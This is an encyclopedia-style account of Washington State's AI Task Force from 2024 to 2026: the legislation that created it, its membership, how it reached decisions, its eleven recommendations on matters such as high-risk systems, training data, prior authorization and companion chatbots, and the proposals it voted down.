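# The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, 2024–2026

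## What was the task force, who sat on it and how did it decide?

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a 19-member advisory body that studied how companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) and proposed policy to the Legislature and Governor of Washington State. The Legislature created it in March 2024 through Senate Bill 5838 (SB 5838), and the Attorney General's Office (AGO) ran it. Its recommendations were not binding, and a proposal for a new law could take effect only if a legislator introduced it as a bill and the bill passed. Over two years, the task force issued three reports with eleven recommendations. It held its last public meeting on April 24, 2026 (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026), and finished its work with a final report on July 1.

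### Washington's AI rules before the task force

When Attorney General Bob Ferguson proposed the task force in late 2023, Washington had guidance on AI for its own agencies but no general law on private use of AI. Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's central information technology agency, had published interim guidelines that August on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. According to the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025), WaTech based them on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. WaTech added the principle that state agencies should use AI to deliver better and more equitable services.

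On January 30, 2024, Governor Jay Inslee went further with Executive Order 24-01, which told state agencies to look for useful generative AI projects, write guidelines for buying and monitoring such systems, plan training for state workers, and work out how to judge the effects on vulnerable communities. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) summarizes the order. The last of the documents it called for were due in January 2025. The order concerned the state's own conduct and put no duty on private companies.

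State law did not define AI "or expressly regulate its use," legislative staff wrote in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024). Older laws on consumer protection and civil rights still applied to companies that used AI, though, and some witnesses at the hearings on SB 5838 thought existing law was enough. The federal government had not enacted binding regulations either. Legislators noted in the bill's opening findings that seven leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and that a presidential order that October directed developers of certain highly capable models to share safety test results with the government.

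### How SB 5838 passed

Ferguson found a sponsor in each party. Senator Joe Nguyen, a Democrat, introduced SB 5838, and Representative Travis Couture, a Republican, introduced the companion bill in the House. Seventeen Democratic and two Republican senators sponsored Nguyen's bill, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Task force proposed to study impacts of artificial intelligence* (2024).

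The Washington State Attorney General's Office first proposed a body of 42 members. Couture's bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1934* (2023), listed all the seats, including two for federally recognized tribes, two for labor, and one each for teachers, students and a cybersecurity expert. Supporters at the first hearing asked for a smaller group, and Nguyen said the sponsors would have to trim it because so many people wanted to join. A Senate committee then cut the task force to nine members in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), which left business, labor and community groups without a vote. Those groups won seats back over the next six weeks, but the tribes did not.

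| Version | Members | Main change in membership | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, December 2023 | 42 | Two tribal seats among them | June 1, 2027 |
| First Senate substitute, January 2024 | 9 | Four legislators, four state offices, one university expert | November 1, 2025 |
| Senate version, February 8, 2024 | 13 | One new seat each for business, community advocates, labor and public safety | July 1, 2026 |
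| House version, February 29, 2024, which became law | 19 | Separate technology and business seats, two more community advocates, and seats for retail, hospitality and the LGBTQ+ community | July 1, 2026 |

(Anyone who looks up the law may meet a different number. In the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024), staff kept the phrase "nine-member executive committee" above a list of nineteen seats. "Executive committee" is the law's name for the voting members.)

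The House added six seats, and three went to business, which had asked for them. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) records a complaint that the bill left business groups out entirely. Trade associations for retail, hospitality and technology testified neither for nor against the bill but pressed for representation. Their three representatives, Crystal Leatherman, Montana Miranda and Kelly Fukai, all became members of the task force. So did Tee Sannon of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington (ACLU-Washington) and Paula Sardinas of the Washington Build Back Black Alliance, who both testified for the bill in the House.

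Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Opponents at the House hearing said the attorney general held a partisan office and that putting AI policy there was "the fox guarding the henhouse." They feared censorship and wanted a guarantee of equal political and ideological representation. A neutral administrator, such as WaTech, was suggested at the Senate hearings. The Legislature came closest to this in *Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), under which the AGO would have run the task force in consultation with the state's chief information officer. The Senate removed the consultation clause before passing the bill.

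Other witnesses worried that regulation would stifle innovation or conflict with federal rules. Some preferred a permanent commission to a temporary task force. As a partial concession, the House added a standing committee on emerging technology to the list of topics for study.

The Senate passed the bill 31–18, the House passed its amended version 68–28, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 30–19 on March 4, 2024. The Washington State Attorney General's Office called this last vote bipartisan, but committee records suggest that the bill had less Republican support than that description implies. Senators Muzzall and Torres, the bill's two Republican sponsors, declined to recommend it in the Senate's budget committee. Representatives Sandlin and Volz had co-sponsored Couture's 42-member version in December, but in February they signed a "do not pass" report on the Senate's bill. Inslee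 signed SB 5838 on March 18, 2024, and it took effect the same day.

Legislators put no money in the act and made the task force conditional on funding in the state budget. The best guide to its cost is an estimate from February 2024, when the bill still gave the task force thirteen seats. In the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2024), the AGO estimated its costs at $659,000 through June 2025 and $528,000 for the following year. The money would pay for two policy analysts, a consultant at $128,000 a year, and small stipends for participants who needed them. WaTech expected to spend another $474,000, bringing the total to about $1.66 million.

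### What the Legislature asked it to study

The law defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data so that computers can do things normally associated with human intelligence or perception, such as computer vision, language processing and content generation. Ferguson's original bill defined it more loosely, as any technology that lets machines simulate human intelligence. The final wording leaves out software that follows hand-written rules and learns nothing from data. Business witnesses told the House that they liked the final wording. The definition applies only within SB 5838, so Washington still had no general legal definition of AI after the bill passed.

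The Legislature listed seventeen required topics, lettered (a) to (q). They fall into five groups:

- **Existing knowledge and law:** a review of the literature on AI's benefits and risks, of current state and federal protections, of civil and criminal remedies, and of two specific matters: copies of a person's voice or likeness, and AI tools in employment decisions (a, b, n, p).
- **Principles:** a definition of ethical AI, guiding principles, and proposed state guidelines on human oversight, security testing, privacy, transparency and accountability (c, o).
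- **Risky uses and their limits:** high-risk uses, appropriate uses by government and business, the legal use of training data, and ways to make AI systems easier to understand (d, f, g, j).
- **Discrimination and civil liberties:** algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified different treatment of people in a protected class that an AI system contributes to, along with biased outputs, racial equity and civil rights (h, i, k, l).
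- **Growth, education and the future:** grants and incentives for innovation, public education, and a permanent committee on emerging technology (e, m, q).

The list grew from ten topics to seventeen as the bill advanced, but the language about regulation became milder. Ferguson's version called for "state regulatory structures" that would require security testing before any generative AI system was released. The final law calls for "guidelines" to inform developers and users, and limits the testing to high-risk systems.

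The task force had three deadlines: the end of 2024 for its preliminary report, December 1, 2025 for the interim one, and July 1, 2026 for the final one. The section of law that created it expires on June 30, 2027. That date fit the original plan, under which the final report was due in June 2027. Legislators later moved the final report up by eleven months but did not change the expiration date.

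### Who held the nineteen seats

The presiding officers of the Senate and House filled four seats with legislators, one from each of the two largest party groups in each chamber. The attorney general chose the other fifteen members, who all had to have experience in technology policy. Attorney General Ferguson announced the first members in June 2024, and Nick Brown succeeded him in January 2025. Six of the original or early members left during the task force's term. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists the final membership, and arrows in the table below mark replacements.

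| Kind of seat | Number | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 4 | Sen. Joe Nguyen (D) → Sen. Marko Liias (D); Sen. Matt Boehnke (R); Rep. Clyde Shavers (D); Rep. Travis Couture (R) |
| State offices | 4 | Governor's Office: Sheri Sawyer → Beau Perschbacher; AGO: Yuki Ishizuka; WaTech: Katy Ruckle; State Auditor: Rick Talbert → Scott Frank |
| Industry | 4 | Washington Technology Industry Association: Kelly Fukai → Terrance Stevenson → Amy Harris; Microsoft: Ryan Harkins; retail: Crystal Leatherman; hospitality: Montana Miranda → Sean DeWitz |
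| Community groups | 4 | Tee Sannon, ACLU-Washington; Vicky Tamaru, buildJUSTLY; Paula Sardinas, Washington Build Back Black Alliance; Leah Koshiyama, Salesforce (LGBTQ+ seat) |
| Labor | 1 | Cherika Carter, Washington State Labor Council, AFL-CIO |
| Academia | 1 | Magdalena Balazinska, University of Washington |
| Police (public safety seat) | 1 | Darrell Lowe, Redmond police chief |

Counted by employer rather than by seat, at least six of the nineteen final members came from companies or trade associations. Three of them, Harris, Harkins and Koshiyama, worked for technology companies or their trade association. Koshiyama represented the LGBTQ+ community but was director of responsible AI at Salesforce, a large software company. Sardinas held a community seat, and the final list gives her job as president of a company, FMS Global Strategies.

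Critics of the AGO's role had reason to object to the task force's structure. The attorney general picked most of the members, and his staff supported the subcommittees, attended their meetings and oversaw the reports. The bylaws also let the AGO remove a member for breaking the code of conduct. But the office had one vote in nineteen and could not appoint or replace the four legislators.

Tribes had no seat on the task force. The law mentions their representatives only as possible members of subcommittees. The AGO acknowledged the omission in its first report and set up a Tribal Advisory Group under its tribal liaison, Asa Washines. Participants raised the energy use of data centers and police use of AI in their communities. Their most consistent concern was data sovereignty, a tribe's ownership and control of data about its people. A separate Business Advisory Group, led by the Association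 of Washington Business and the National Federation of Independent Business, commented on draft recommendations. Neither advisory group could vote, but the task force's voting members included business representatives.

### How a draft became a recommendation

The eight subcommittees named in the law did the early work. At the first meeting, on July 26, 2024, members added three more, on ethical AI and governance, transportation, and climate and energy. (The Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting* lists four, including one on a permanent committee, but the official report lists three.) Participants soon complained that the eleven groups overlapped, and on October 29 the task force merged three pairs, which brought the number back to eight. Each member committed to joining at least two, though that December the Washington State Attorney General's Office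 listed Boehnke on only one, and Couture and Ishizuka on none.

At the same October meeting, members adopted bylaws and elected Nguyen, Couture, Ruckle, Carter, Fukai and Leatherman to a six-person leadership committee to set priorities. The committee had two legislators, a state official, a labor leader and two people from trade associations, but nobody from the community seats.

A recommendation then went through these steps:

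1. A subcommittee chose a subject, heard from experts and affected groups, and drafted findings and a proposal.
2. Once the subcommittee approved the draft, it sent it to the full task force.
3. The draft went out to a mailing list of more than 300 people and onto the AGO's website for comment.
4. The full task force discussed the proposal at a public meeting, where anyone interested could speak.
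5. Members voted by roll call. If a simple majority said yes, the recommendation went to the Legislature and Governor.

The bylaws favored consensus and required the minutes and reports to note dissent. A majority of members made a quorum. Members could send a proxy in limited circumstances, but the state's open meetings law ruled out electronic voting. The reports list each member's votes by name.

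The earlier stages are harder to follow. The AGO counted more than 75 subcommittee meetings, "many open to the public," but its website lists 26, some with a recording but no minutes. The site also lists nine meetings of the full task force.

Trade associations had told legislators that the two-year schedule was too short, but at the first meeting Changlin Li, of the AI Safety Awareness Group in Seattle, argued in a public comment that it was too long. "AI is not kind to organizations that move on a scale of years," he said, and he urged members to think in weeks and months because some researchers expected superhuman AI as early as 2027. The law allowed the task force to give advice before the two years were up, and it approved its first recommendation that December, less than five months after the first meeting. But the AGO's list shows no further meeting of the full task force until July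 18, 2025, after that year's legislative session had ended. Legislators therefore had only one recommendation during the 2025 session, and they received the next eight in December 2025.

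## What did the reports of December 2024 and December 2025 recommend?

The preliminary report of December 30, 2024 recommended one small change to a criminal law. Three of the eight recommendations in the interim report of December 1, 2025 would put substantial new duties on private companies: developers of AI models, developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and health insurers.

### The preliminary report: fabricated images of children

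In 2024 the Legislature unanimously passed Substitute House Bill 1999 (SHB 1999), which extended the state's laws on child sexual abuse material to fabricated images. These include pictures that generative AI makes from a prompt and pictures in which someone has put a child's face on another body. But SHB 1999 covered a fabricated image only if it showed an "identifiable" minor. The task force recommended deleting that condition, so that creating, possessing or sharing such an image would be illegal even if no one could tell who the child was.

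The Washington State Attorney General's Office explained that the word made the law harder to enforce. Real images of abuse are illegal whoever the child is, but an officer who finds an image may not know whether it is real or fabricated, as witnesses pointed out when the Legislature considered SHB 1999. If nobody can identify the child either, a prosecutor may struggle to show that the image is illegal.

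Fabricated images also take up investigators' time. Police and online services recognize known images by their hash values, which work like fingerprints, but even a slight edit changes the hash. Scanning software therefore fails to recognize an altered copy of an old image, and investigators may search for a child who does not exist. In 2023, law enforcement agencies asked the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for help with more than 32 million images and videos, though that figure does not separate real from fabricated material. Deleting "identifiable" would directly address the problem of proof, but it would reduce the number of images only if the threat of prosecution deterred people from making them.

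The task force approved the recommendation on December 16, 2024, five days after releasing the draft. Three members who missed the meeting (Sheri Sawyer, Scott Frank and Vicky Tamaru) expressed support.

Summit Law Group, a law firm that advises technology companies, wrote that the 49-page report "largely reiterates familiar information," but called its one recommendation simple, practical and effective. Much of the report consists of background, the text of SB 5838, the bylaws and a survey of AI laws elsewhere. However, the task force had met for the first time only that July.

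The advocacy group Transparency Coalition was more generous in *Washington State AI Task Force raises AI transparency, accountability as priorities* (2025), crediting the task force with "strong recommendations" on transparency and accountability. Those were only plans for the coming year, and the group had a stake in them because its founders had worked with legislators to have SB 5838 address training data.

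### The interim report and its votes

The task force had expected to issue recommendations throughout 2025, but it voted on all eight on August 21 and September 25. In the report's opening letter, Attorney General Nick Brown argued that states had to act because the federal government would not. Earlier that year, the U.S. House had included a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation in a bill, but the Senate dropped the ban from its version.

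| Recommendation | Date of vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the NIST principles | August 21 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Disclose training data | September 25 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Govern high-risk AI systems | September 25 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Invest in education | September 25 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Limit AI in prior authorization | September 25 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Develop workplace guidelines | September 25 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
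| Disclose police use of AI | August 21 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fund innovation grants | September 25 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A majority of the full membership approved every recommendation, and members cast only five no votes in all. This does not mean they agreed on how to regulate AI, because several recommendations leave the hardest questions to the Legislature and others mainly call for funding or further study.

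### The NIST principles

The first recommendation asked the Legislature to adopt the principles in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. As the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force summarized them, a trustworthy AI system is:

- valid and reliable, so that it does the job it is meant for and does it consistently;
- safe for people, property and the environment;
- secure and resilient, so that it resists misuse and recovers quickly from failures;
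- accountable and transparent, with clear responsibility for it and suitable information about it;
- explainable and interpretable, so that users can learn how it works and what its output means;
- privacy-enhanced, for example through consent and through limits on the data it collects;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

For government bodies, the task force added WaTech's principle that AI should serve a public purpose. It saw an advantage in NIST's list because others already used it. Microsoft had endorsed NIST's approach, IBM had checked its own policies against the framework, and California had drawn on it in guidance for public agencies.

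The interim report's summary describes the principles as a framework for developing and using AI in Washington. The full recommendation is weaker and would make them "guiding principles for the consideration of public policy." Legislators would consult them when writing laws, but companies would not have to follow them. Summit Law Group's *Washington's AI Task Force Interim Report Explained* predicted that agencies would nonetheless apply the principles when buying AI systems and that business customers might do the same.

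### High-risk AI systems

The task force went further with systems that can significantly affect people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights. For these systems, it recommended that the Legislature require companies to follow a full risk-management procedure, which NIST offers only as voluntary guidance. It argued that rules should be proportionate to possible harm, with close oversight in fields such as healthcare and finance and little burden on the many low-risk uses of AI.

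To decide whether a use is high-risk, regulators would consider four factors:

1. its effect on fundamental rights, especially privacy, freedom from discrimination and access to critical services;
2. the severity of the harm if a decision is wrong or biased, such as lost money, a lost opportunity or an injury;
3. the vulnerability of the people affected, such as children, patients or marginalized groups;
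4. the context and sector, with particular attention to areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and recruitment.

Software that ranks job applicants would clearly qualify because it is used in recruitment, can keep someone from getting a job, and can discriminate. A program that schedules hospital appointments is a harder case because it deals with patients in a sensitive sector, but most of its mistakes would be minor. The task force did not say how to weigh the factors or which agency would apply them.

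Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to adopt a recognized governance framework and tell the public how they manage risks to privacy, fairness, safety and reliability. The task force gave three examples of acceptable frameworks: NIST's; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI; and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act.

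They do not suit every company equally. The EU code's risk procedures cover advanced general-purpose models, so the code would be of limited use to a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool.

To support this recommendation, the task force wrote that compliance with the NIST framework was already "mandatory" for any vendor selling AI services to the state. It cited a sentence in WaTech's guidelines, but that sentence says only that the state intends to follow NIST's principles and does not put a duty on vendors.

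The proposal was also less demanding than Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the AGO had described in the preliminary report. Colorado's law required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems, tell consumers what part AI had played in a decision, and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Washington's task force proposed none of these requirements for high-risk systems in general, and it suggested no penalty or enforcer. Colorado has since replaced its law with a more conciliatory one, according to GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down*.

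The task force also recommended that the Legislature evaluate high-risk uses of AI and decide whether any needed further safeguards, restrictions or "outright bans," but it did not name any use that it would ban.

### Training data

An AI model learns patterns from its training data, including its errors and gaps. For example, the task force said a facial recognition system trained mostly on white faces may struggle to recognize people with darker skin. It also warned that developers may collect medical records, social media posts or copyrighted works without permission. It recommended requiring developers to publish information about the data and how they process it.

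About the data itself, they would have to disclose:

- where it came from and how they acquired it;
- how much there is and of what types;
- how they prepared and annotated it;
- how well it represents different demographic groups, types of content and languages.

About their methods, they would have to explain:

- how they check the data for bias before training and what they do about it;
- how they find and handle sensitive personal data;
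- how they develop a model and keep track of its versions.

Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information that the law protects. This exception could remove much of the second list, because the task force described companies' ways of processing data as "sophisticated proprietary methods." The task force did not say who would decide whether a developer's claim of secrecy was valid. It also avoided the question of which data developers may use. SB 5838 had asked for recommendations on the "appropriate and legal use of training data," but a developer could meet the proposed requirement by disclosing that it had used copyrighted books, whether or not it had a right to them.

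Members from industry had raised other problems in July, when the task force discussed House Bill 1168, a training-data bill by one of its members, Representative Clyde Shavers. Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025) describes the meeting. Leah Koshiyama of Salesforce wanted a clear line between companies that create models and companies that build services on top of them. Crystal Leatherman, who represented retailers, worried that a business could become a "developer" by accident if it modified an AI tool it had bought. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft suggested that disclosure should cover the data behind models (such as GPT-4), not the systems that companies build on them (such as ChatGPT).

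The final recommendation refers to data for training models, which fits Harkins's suggestion, but it does not define "developer" or set a size threshold. Shavers's bill would have applied only to developers with at least a million monthly users in Washington, and he told members he had companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google in mind.

At the same meeting, members discussed a second Shavers bill, on identifying AI-generated content. Harkins preferred to rely on signed data attached to a file, warning that many tools for detecting such content were inaccurate. The interim report makes no recommendation on this subject.

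### Prior authorization

Prior authorization is the approval a patient needs from an insurer before the insurer will cover a treatment. Insurers increasingly use AI to compare requests with clinical guidelines and patient records. The task force was concerned that insurers may demand authorization more often, because software makes it nearly free for them to decide a request while patients and doctors still bear the delay and the paperwork. Many of the existing demands looked unnecessary. In a 2021 study, Washington's Office of the Insurance Commissioner found that insurers approved every request for 75% of the service codes that required authorization.

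The core of the recommendation is that software may say yes on its own but may not say no. Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover an MRI scan of a patient's knee:

1. The insurer's software checks the request against the same or equivalent criteria that the insurer's own clinicians use. If the request meets them, the software can approve the scan without human review.
2. If the request seems to fail the test of medical necessity, the software cannot refuse it. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional working within their scope of practice, has to decide.
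3. If that person refuses the scan, delays it or changes it with the help of AI, the insurer has to explain why in plain language and should cite the relevant guideline or criterion.
4. If the patient appeals, the software may overturn the refusal by itself, but only a clinician may uphold it.

Insurers would also have to assess their tools periodically for unfair effects, delays and burdens on doctors. Independent auditors would check the tools' accuracy, and the results would go to regulators or the public.

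The requirement for a clinician covers only refusals based on medical necessity. It does not apply if an insurer refuses a scan because the patient's policy excludes it. The Washington State Attorney General's Office left out this limit when it announced the report, writing that clinicians would make "any decision" to deny, delay or modify health services.

A human decision may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The task force warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust software even when other information contradicts it. A hurried clinician could accept the software's suggested refusals one after another, and the recommendation sets no minimum standard for the review. The audits might catch this if auditors examined both the software and how clinicians made their decisions.

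### Police, employers, schools and startups

The police recommendation was the most divisive. The task force listed as risky generative AI that drafts officers' reports and may invent facts, software that predicts crime from biased historical data, license plate readers and facial recognition. It proposed that police agencies disclose which AI technologies they use, and that officers attest that they have checked any report created or "extensively modified" with AI for inaccurate information.

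Agencies could choose how to disclose, for example on a website or a sign. The duty to attest is less strict than a policy already in force in King County, the state's largest, where the Prosecuting Attorney's Office had told police it would not accept AI-generated reports.

GeekWire reported that three members voted no, including the ACLU's representative, but did not give their reasons. The recommendation would not restrict any of the tools, so a member could have voted no without opposing disclosure. The subcommittee that drafted it had no member from a civil liberties group, and its co-chairs were a police chief and a retail lobbyist.

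The main workplace proposal is an advisory group of workers, unions, employers and others that would write principles for AI at work. The detailed text adds that employers "must disclose" AI that directly affects employees, for instance in monitoring, discipline, firing and promotion. It also says that AI should never be the sole basis for an important employment decision, and that workers should be able to appeal and to see a summary of the data used to evaluate them.

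The task force would let these duties vary with a company's industry, size, and technical and financial means, but it did not say what a small employer would still have to do for its workers. Its examples of AI that employers would have to disclose also leave out hiring, although its findings begin with software that screens résumés and scores video interviews.

On education, the task force asked for more money for science and technology teaching, teacher training, rural internet access and college AI programs. It named no amount and said the money could come from the state, the federal government or private donors. Members advised against state legislation on AI use or instruction in K-12 schools "at this time," saying that teachers were already overburdened and that mandated curricula did not always suit local needs. They also argued that good AI education depends on good general education,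 and that many schools still had large classes and too few devices.

The grant program would support startups, research institutions and companies whose AI projects benefit the public, with priority for small businesses. The task force was concerned about founders outside the Seattle area, who have less access to investors. Because the state was short of money, any state contribution would depend on matching funds from other sources.

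### How industry and advocates responded

Industry objected mainly to the cost of compliance. In August 2026, GeekWire reported from a panel at AI House, a Seattle startup incubator, that technology representatives at task force meetings had opposed rules on AI development that would add "procedural hoops." Founders in the panel's audience asked the task force to consider what complicated state rules would cost a small company. Jacob Colker, who runs AI House, said a startup with five employees does not have the legal staff of a trillion-dollar company.

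The interim report only partly addresses this objection. Employers' duties would vary with their size, and a startup with a low-risk product would not be subject to the governance requirements. But the recommendations on training data and high-risk systems make no exception for small developers.

Some advocates thought the task force had already conceded too much. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition and a former startup founder, told the panel that other industries accept disclosure as standard practice. He argued that AI developers should not avoid it by citing trade secrets or the volume of their data. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who was not on the task force, wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay for its costs to society, such as retraining workers. He doubted that the recommendations did enough to ensure this.

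GeekWire noted that the interim report made no specific recommendations on AI in elections, intellectual property or companion chatbots, though other states were already legislating on these subjects. The task force planned to take up companion chatbots in 2026, along with data centers' energy and water use.

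## What did the final report of July 2026 add, and what was voted down?

The final report of July 1, 2026 added two recommendations to the task force's earlier nine. One was to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user, and the other was to set up a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology. Members approved both on April 24, at their last meeting. They also rejected three proposals. Two would have given unions a larger role when public employers adopt AI, and the third concerned data centers.

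*Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), a summary by an insurance agents' lobbyist, describes the same risk-based approach that the task force took in its interim report.

### The votes of April 24

The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) announced which two proposals passed but gave no vote counts. The counts below come from Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026). An AI system wrote that article from the meeting, and it carries a warning that AI makes mistakes. It has at least one error, since it places the meeting on a Thursday and April 24 was a Friday. The minutes, linked from the office's task force page, are a better source for the exact votes.

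| Proposal | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate companion chatbots | Majority, count not given | Not given | Passed |
| Give unions six months' notice of major generative AI changes | 8 | 9 (1 abstained) | Failed |
| Issue guidance on data centers | 6 | 10 | Failed |
| Strengthen public employees' bargaining rights over AI | 3 | 12 | Failed |
| Create a permanent advisory body | 15 | Not given | Passed |

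No recommendation drew more than three no votes in 2025. The April proposals were more specific about who would have to do what, and several would have required public employers to spend time or money.

### Companion chatbots

Crystal Leatherman, the retail representative, presented the chatbot proposal at a meeting on April 10. According to Citizen Portal's *Task force endorses guardrails for AI 'companion' chatbots* (2026), the proposal called for human oversight, independent testing and privacy safeguards for minors. Members wanted it to cover only companion chatbots, not search engines or shops' customer service bots. They still had to decide what the independent tests should examine and how to word the disclosures to users.

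The Legislature passed a companion chatbot law, House Bill 2225, shortly before the task force voted. Leatherman said much of the proposal matched the law, and members agreed to acknowledge the overlap in the final report. The recommendation therefore largely endorsed the new law.

### A permanent advisory body

SB 5838 had asked the task force for recommendations on a continuing committee. Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* (2026) reports that under the April 10 draft, the new body would do research and advise lawmakers, as well as agencies that lack their own experts.

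Members largely agreed on the proposed body's purpose but had to decide how much power it should have. An oversight agency might inspect a system and order changes to it, while an advisory body could only study the system and report its findings. Most members who spoke preferred an advisory body. Katy Ruckle of WaTech pointed out that her agency already did related work for state agencies, so a new regulator could have duplicated some of it. An advisory body would also be cheaper to start, and members were worried about funding.

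Mary Joyce, the founder of a policy consulting firm, objected on April 24 that changing "oversight" to "advisory" was "watering down the power of that body." Her criticism was partly fair, because an agency or company could ignore the body's advice. But the task force had no power to create a regulator, and a proposal for one would have needed more money and a longer law.

Members discussed the AGO, WaTech and the Department of Commerce as possible hosts for a permanent body. Several suggested that the AGO could keep providing policy support in the meantime. Nobody identified funding, and members accepted that the body might have to wait for a future state budget.

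The task force recommended a standing advisory body but did not create one. In August 2026, Brewer listed it among the recommendations for which no legislator had yet introduced a bill. Citizen Portal's article on the April 24 meeting ends by wrongly saying that the task force "left a standing advisory body in place."

The AGO has a new Tech Policy Team instead, led by Yuki Ishizuka, who held the AGO's seat on the task force. He told GeekWire that the team would study emerging technologies and bring in outside expertise. This keeps some of the task force's knowledge in state government. But the team is staff in an elected official's office, and it does not give legislators, unions and companies a vote as the task force did, so people who objected in 2024 to putting AI policy under the attorney general have more reason to object now.

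Attorney General Brown and 25 other attorneys general also asked for federal oversight and international cooperation to prevent AI systems from escaping human control (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*). None of the task force's eleven recommendations addresses that danger.

### Six months' notice to unions

The closest vote was on a proposal that Ruckle presented for the subcommittee on government. It combined statewide guidelines on generative AI with a requirement to notify unions six months before consequential changes. According to Citizen Portal's *Task force weighs 6‑month labor notice for state AI use* (2026), Ruckle took the six-month period from an Office of Financial Management (OFM) directive that already applied to executive agencies. OFM had also discussed generative AI with state employees'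 unions in a workgroup. The workgroup's report, *Impact generative AI on state workforce*, stressed that the effects on state jobs were uncertain.

Supporters said workers would suffer if agencies left them out of decisions that changed their pay or hours. They cited payroll errors after recent launches of human resources systems. The example does not depend on AI, but it shows how a badly planned system can harm employees who had no say in choosing it.

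The opposing arguments were mainly practical:

- TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, said six months was unusual for adopting technology and could delay modernization that agencies needed.
- Members were concerned about the cost and the burden on agencies.
- Some warned of "shadow IT," where employees start using a tool before their agency has approved it. A long waiting period could make this more common, since anyone can open a chatbot in a browser.

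Senator Marko Liias raised the opposite concern, that "there may be some tools where 6 months may not be enough time," and suggested replacing the fixed period with "meaningful advance notice." That wording would have suited both a small software update and a system that replaces a whole office's work, but agencies and unions would have had to argue over what counted as meaningful.

On April 10, members also had not decided whether the proposal should cover cities and counties, or whether the guidelines should be mandatory. The 8–9 vote left OFM's directive unchanged. Unions mainly lost the chance to extend the same notice to other public employers.

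### Bargaining over AI

A duty to bargain would require a state agency to negotiate with the union before using software that scores its employees' performance, while a duty to give notice would only require the agency to tell the union and wait before going ahead.

The Washington State Labor Council's *Public Sector AI* (2025) explains why unions wanted the second duty. State law reserves some decisions to management, and the council said this meant that state employees, unlike workers in private companies, could not bargain over any workplace technology. The council argued that legislators, who had written the rule more than twenty years earlier, could not have foreseen AI.

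Representative Lisa Parshley had already introduced a bill to change this, House Bill 1622. According to a committee summary (Washington State Legislature, 2025), it would have required most state and local employers to bargain over AI that affected wages, hours or other terms of employment. The House passed the bill mostly along party lines, but it stalled in the Senate. Parshley took the idea to the task force in November 2025, according to GeekWire's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules*. Business groups and city officials had argued that the bill would give employees too much power over managers and slow innovation.

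Cherika Carter of the Labor Council presented the task force's version in April. Citizen Portal's *Task force debates extending bargaining rights when AI affects wages and evaluations* (2026) reports that she described it as a targeted measure for AI that directly affects wages, performance evaluations or job security. Carter, a former pharmacy technician, said union representation had helped her when her employer brought in new technology.

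Opponents said bargaining could delay tools that save money, such as AI that finds leaks faster. The example was weak against Carter's proposal because a leak detector would not normally affect anyone's pay or evaluation, though it might affect job security if the employer then needed fewer inspectors. Members criticized the draft for lacking citations and a clear threshold for such cases. They also worried that employees without a union might get useful tools sooner than their unionized colleagues.

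On April 24, members added that the proposal would impose large new costs and could conflict with management rights. The objection about management rights restates the disagreement, since the proposal was meant to take some decisions about AI out of management's exclusive control. If the reported counts are correct, at least five members who voted for notice did not vote for bargaining.

The Labor Council did not accept the result as final. In July 2026 it adopted a *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), which commits it to seek bargaining rights over AI for every worker in the state and the removal of AI from the technology that management-rights laws cover.

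### Data centers

Paula Sardinas presented the data center proposal for the subcommittee on industry and innovation. Data centers bring investment but use large amounts of electricity and water. According to Citizen Portal's *Task force recommends stricter siting and cost allocation for data centers* (2026), Sardinas argued that data center owners should pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades their facilities require. The Department of Ecology would develop best practices for protecting water, air quality and tribal treaty rights, and for involving local communities.

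The draft needed better evidence. One speaker on April 10 pointed out that it cited an AI-generated website. Others asked whether the state had enough power and transmission capacity for new data centers, or whether the centers might pay for new generation. Several members asked whether companies were building them disproportionately near underserved communities.

By April 24, the debate had shifted to whether the task force should address the subject at all. Charlie Brown, speaking for a coalition of data centers, said electricity rates should be left to local utilities or the state's Utilities and Transportation Commission. Some members preferred to leave the matter to the Governor's Data Center Workgroup. Joyce objected to an edit that removed references to electricity use, saying it could "pretend that there's not an energy issue."

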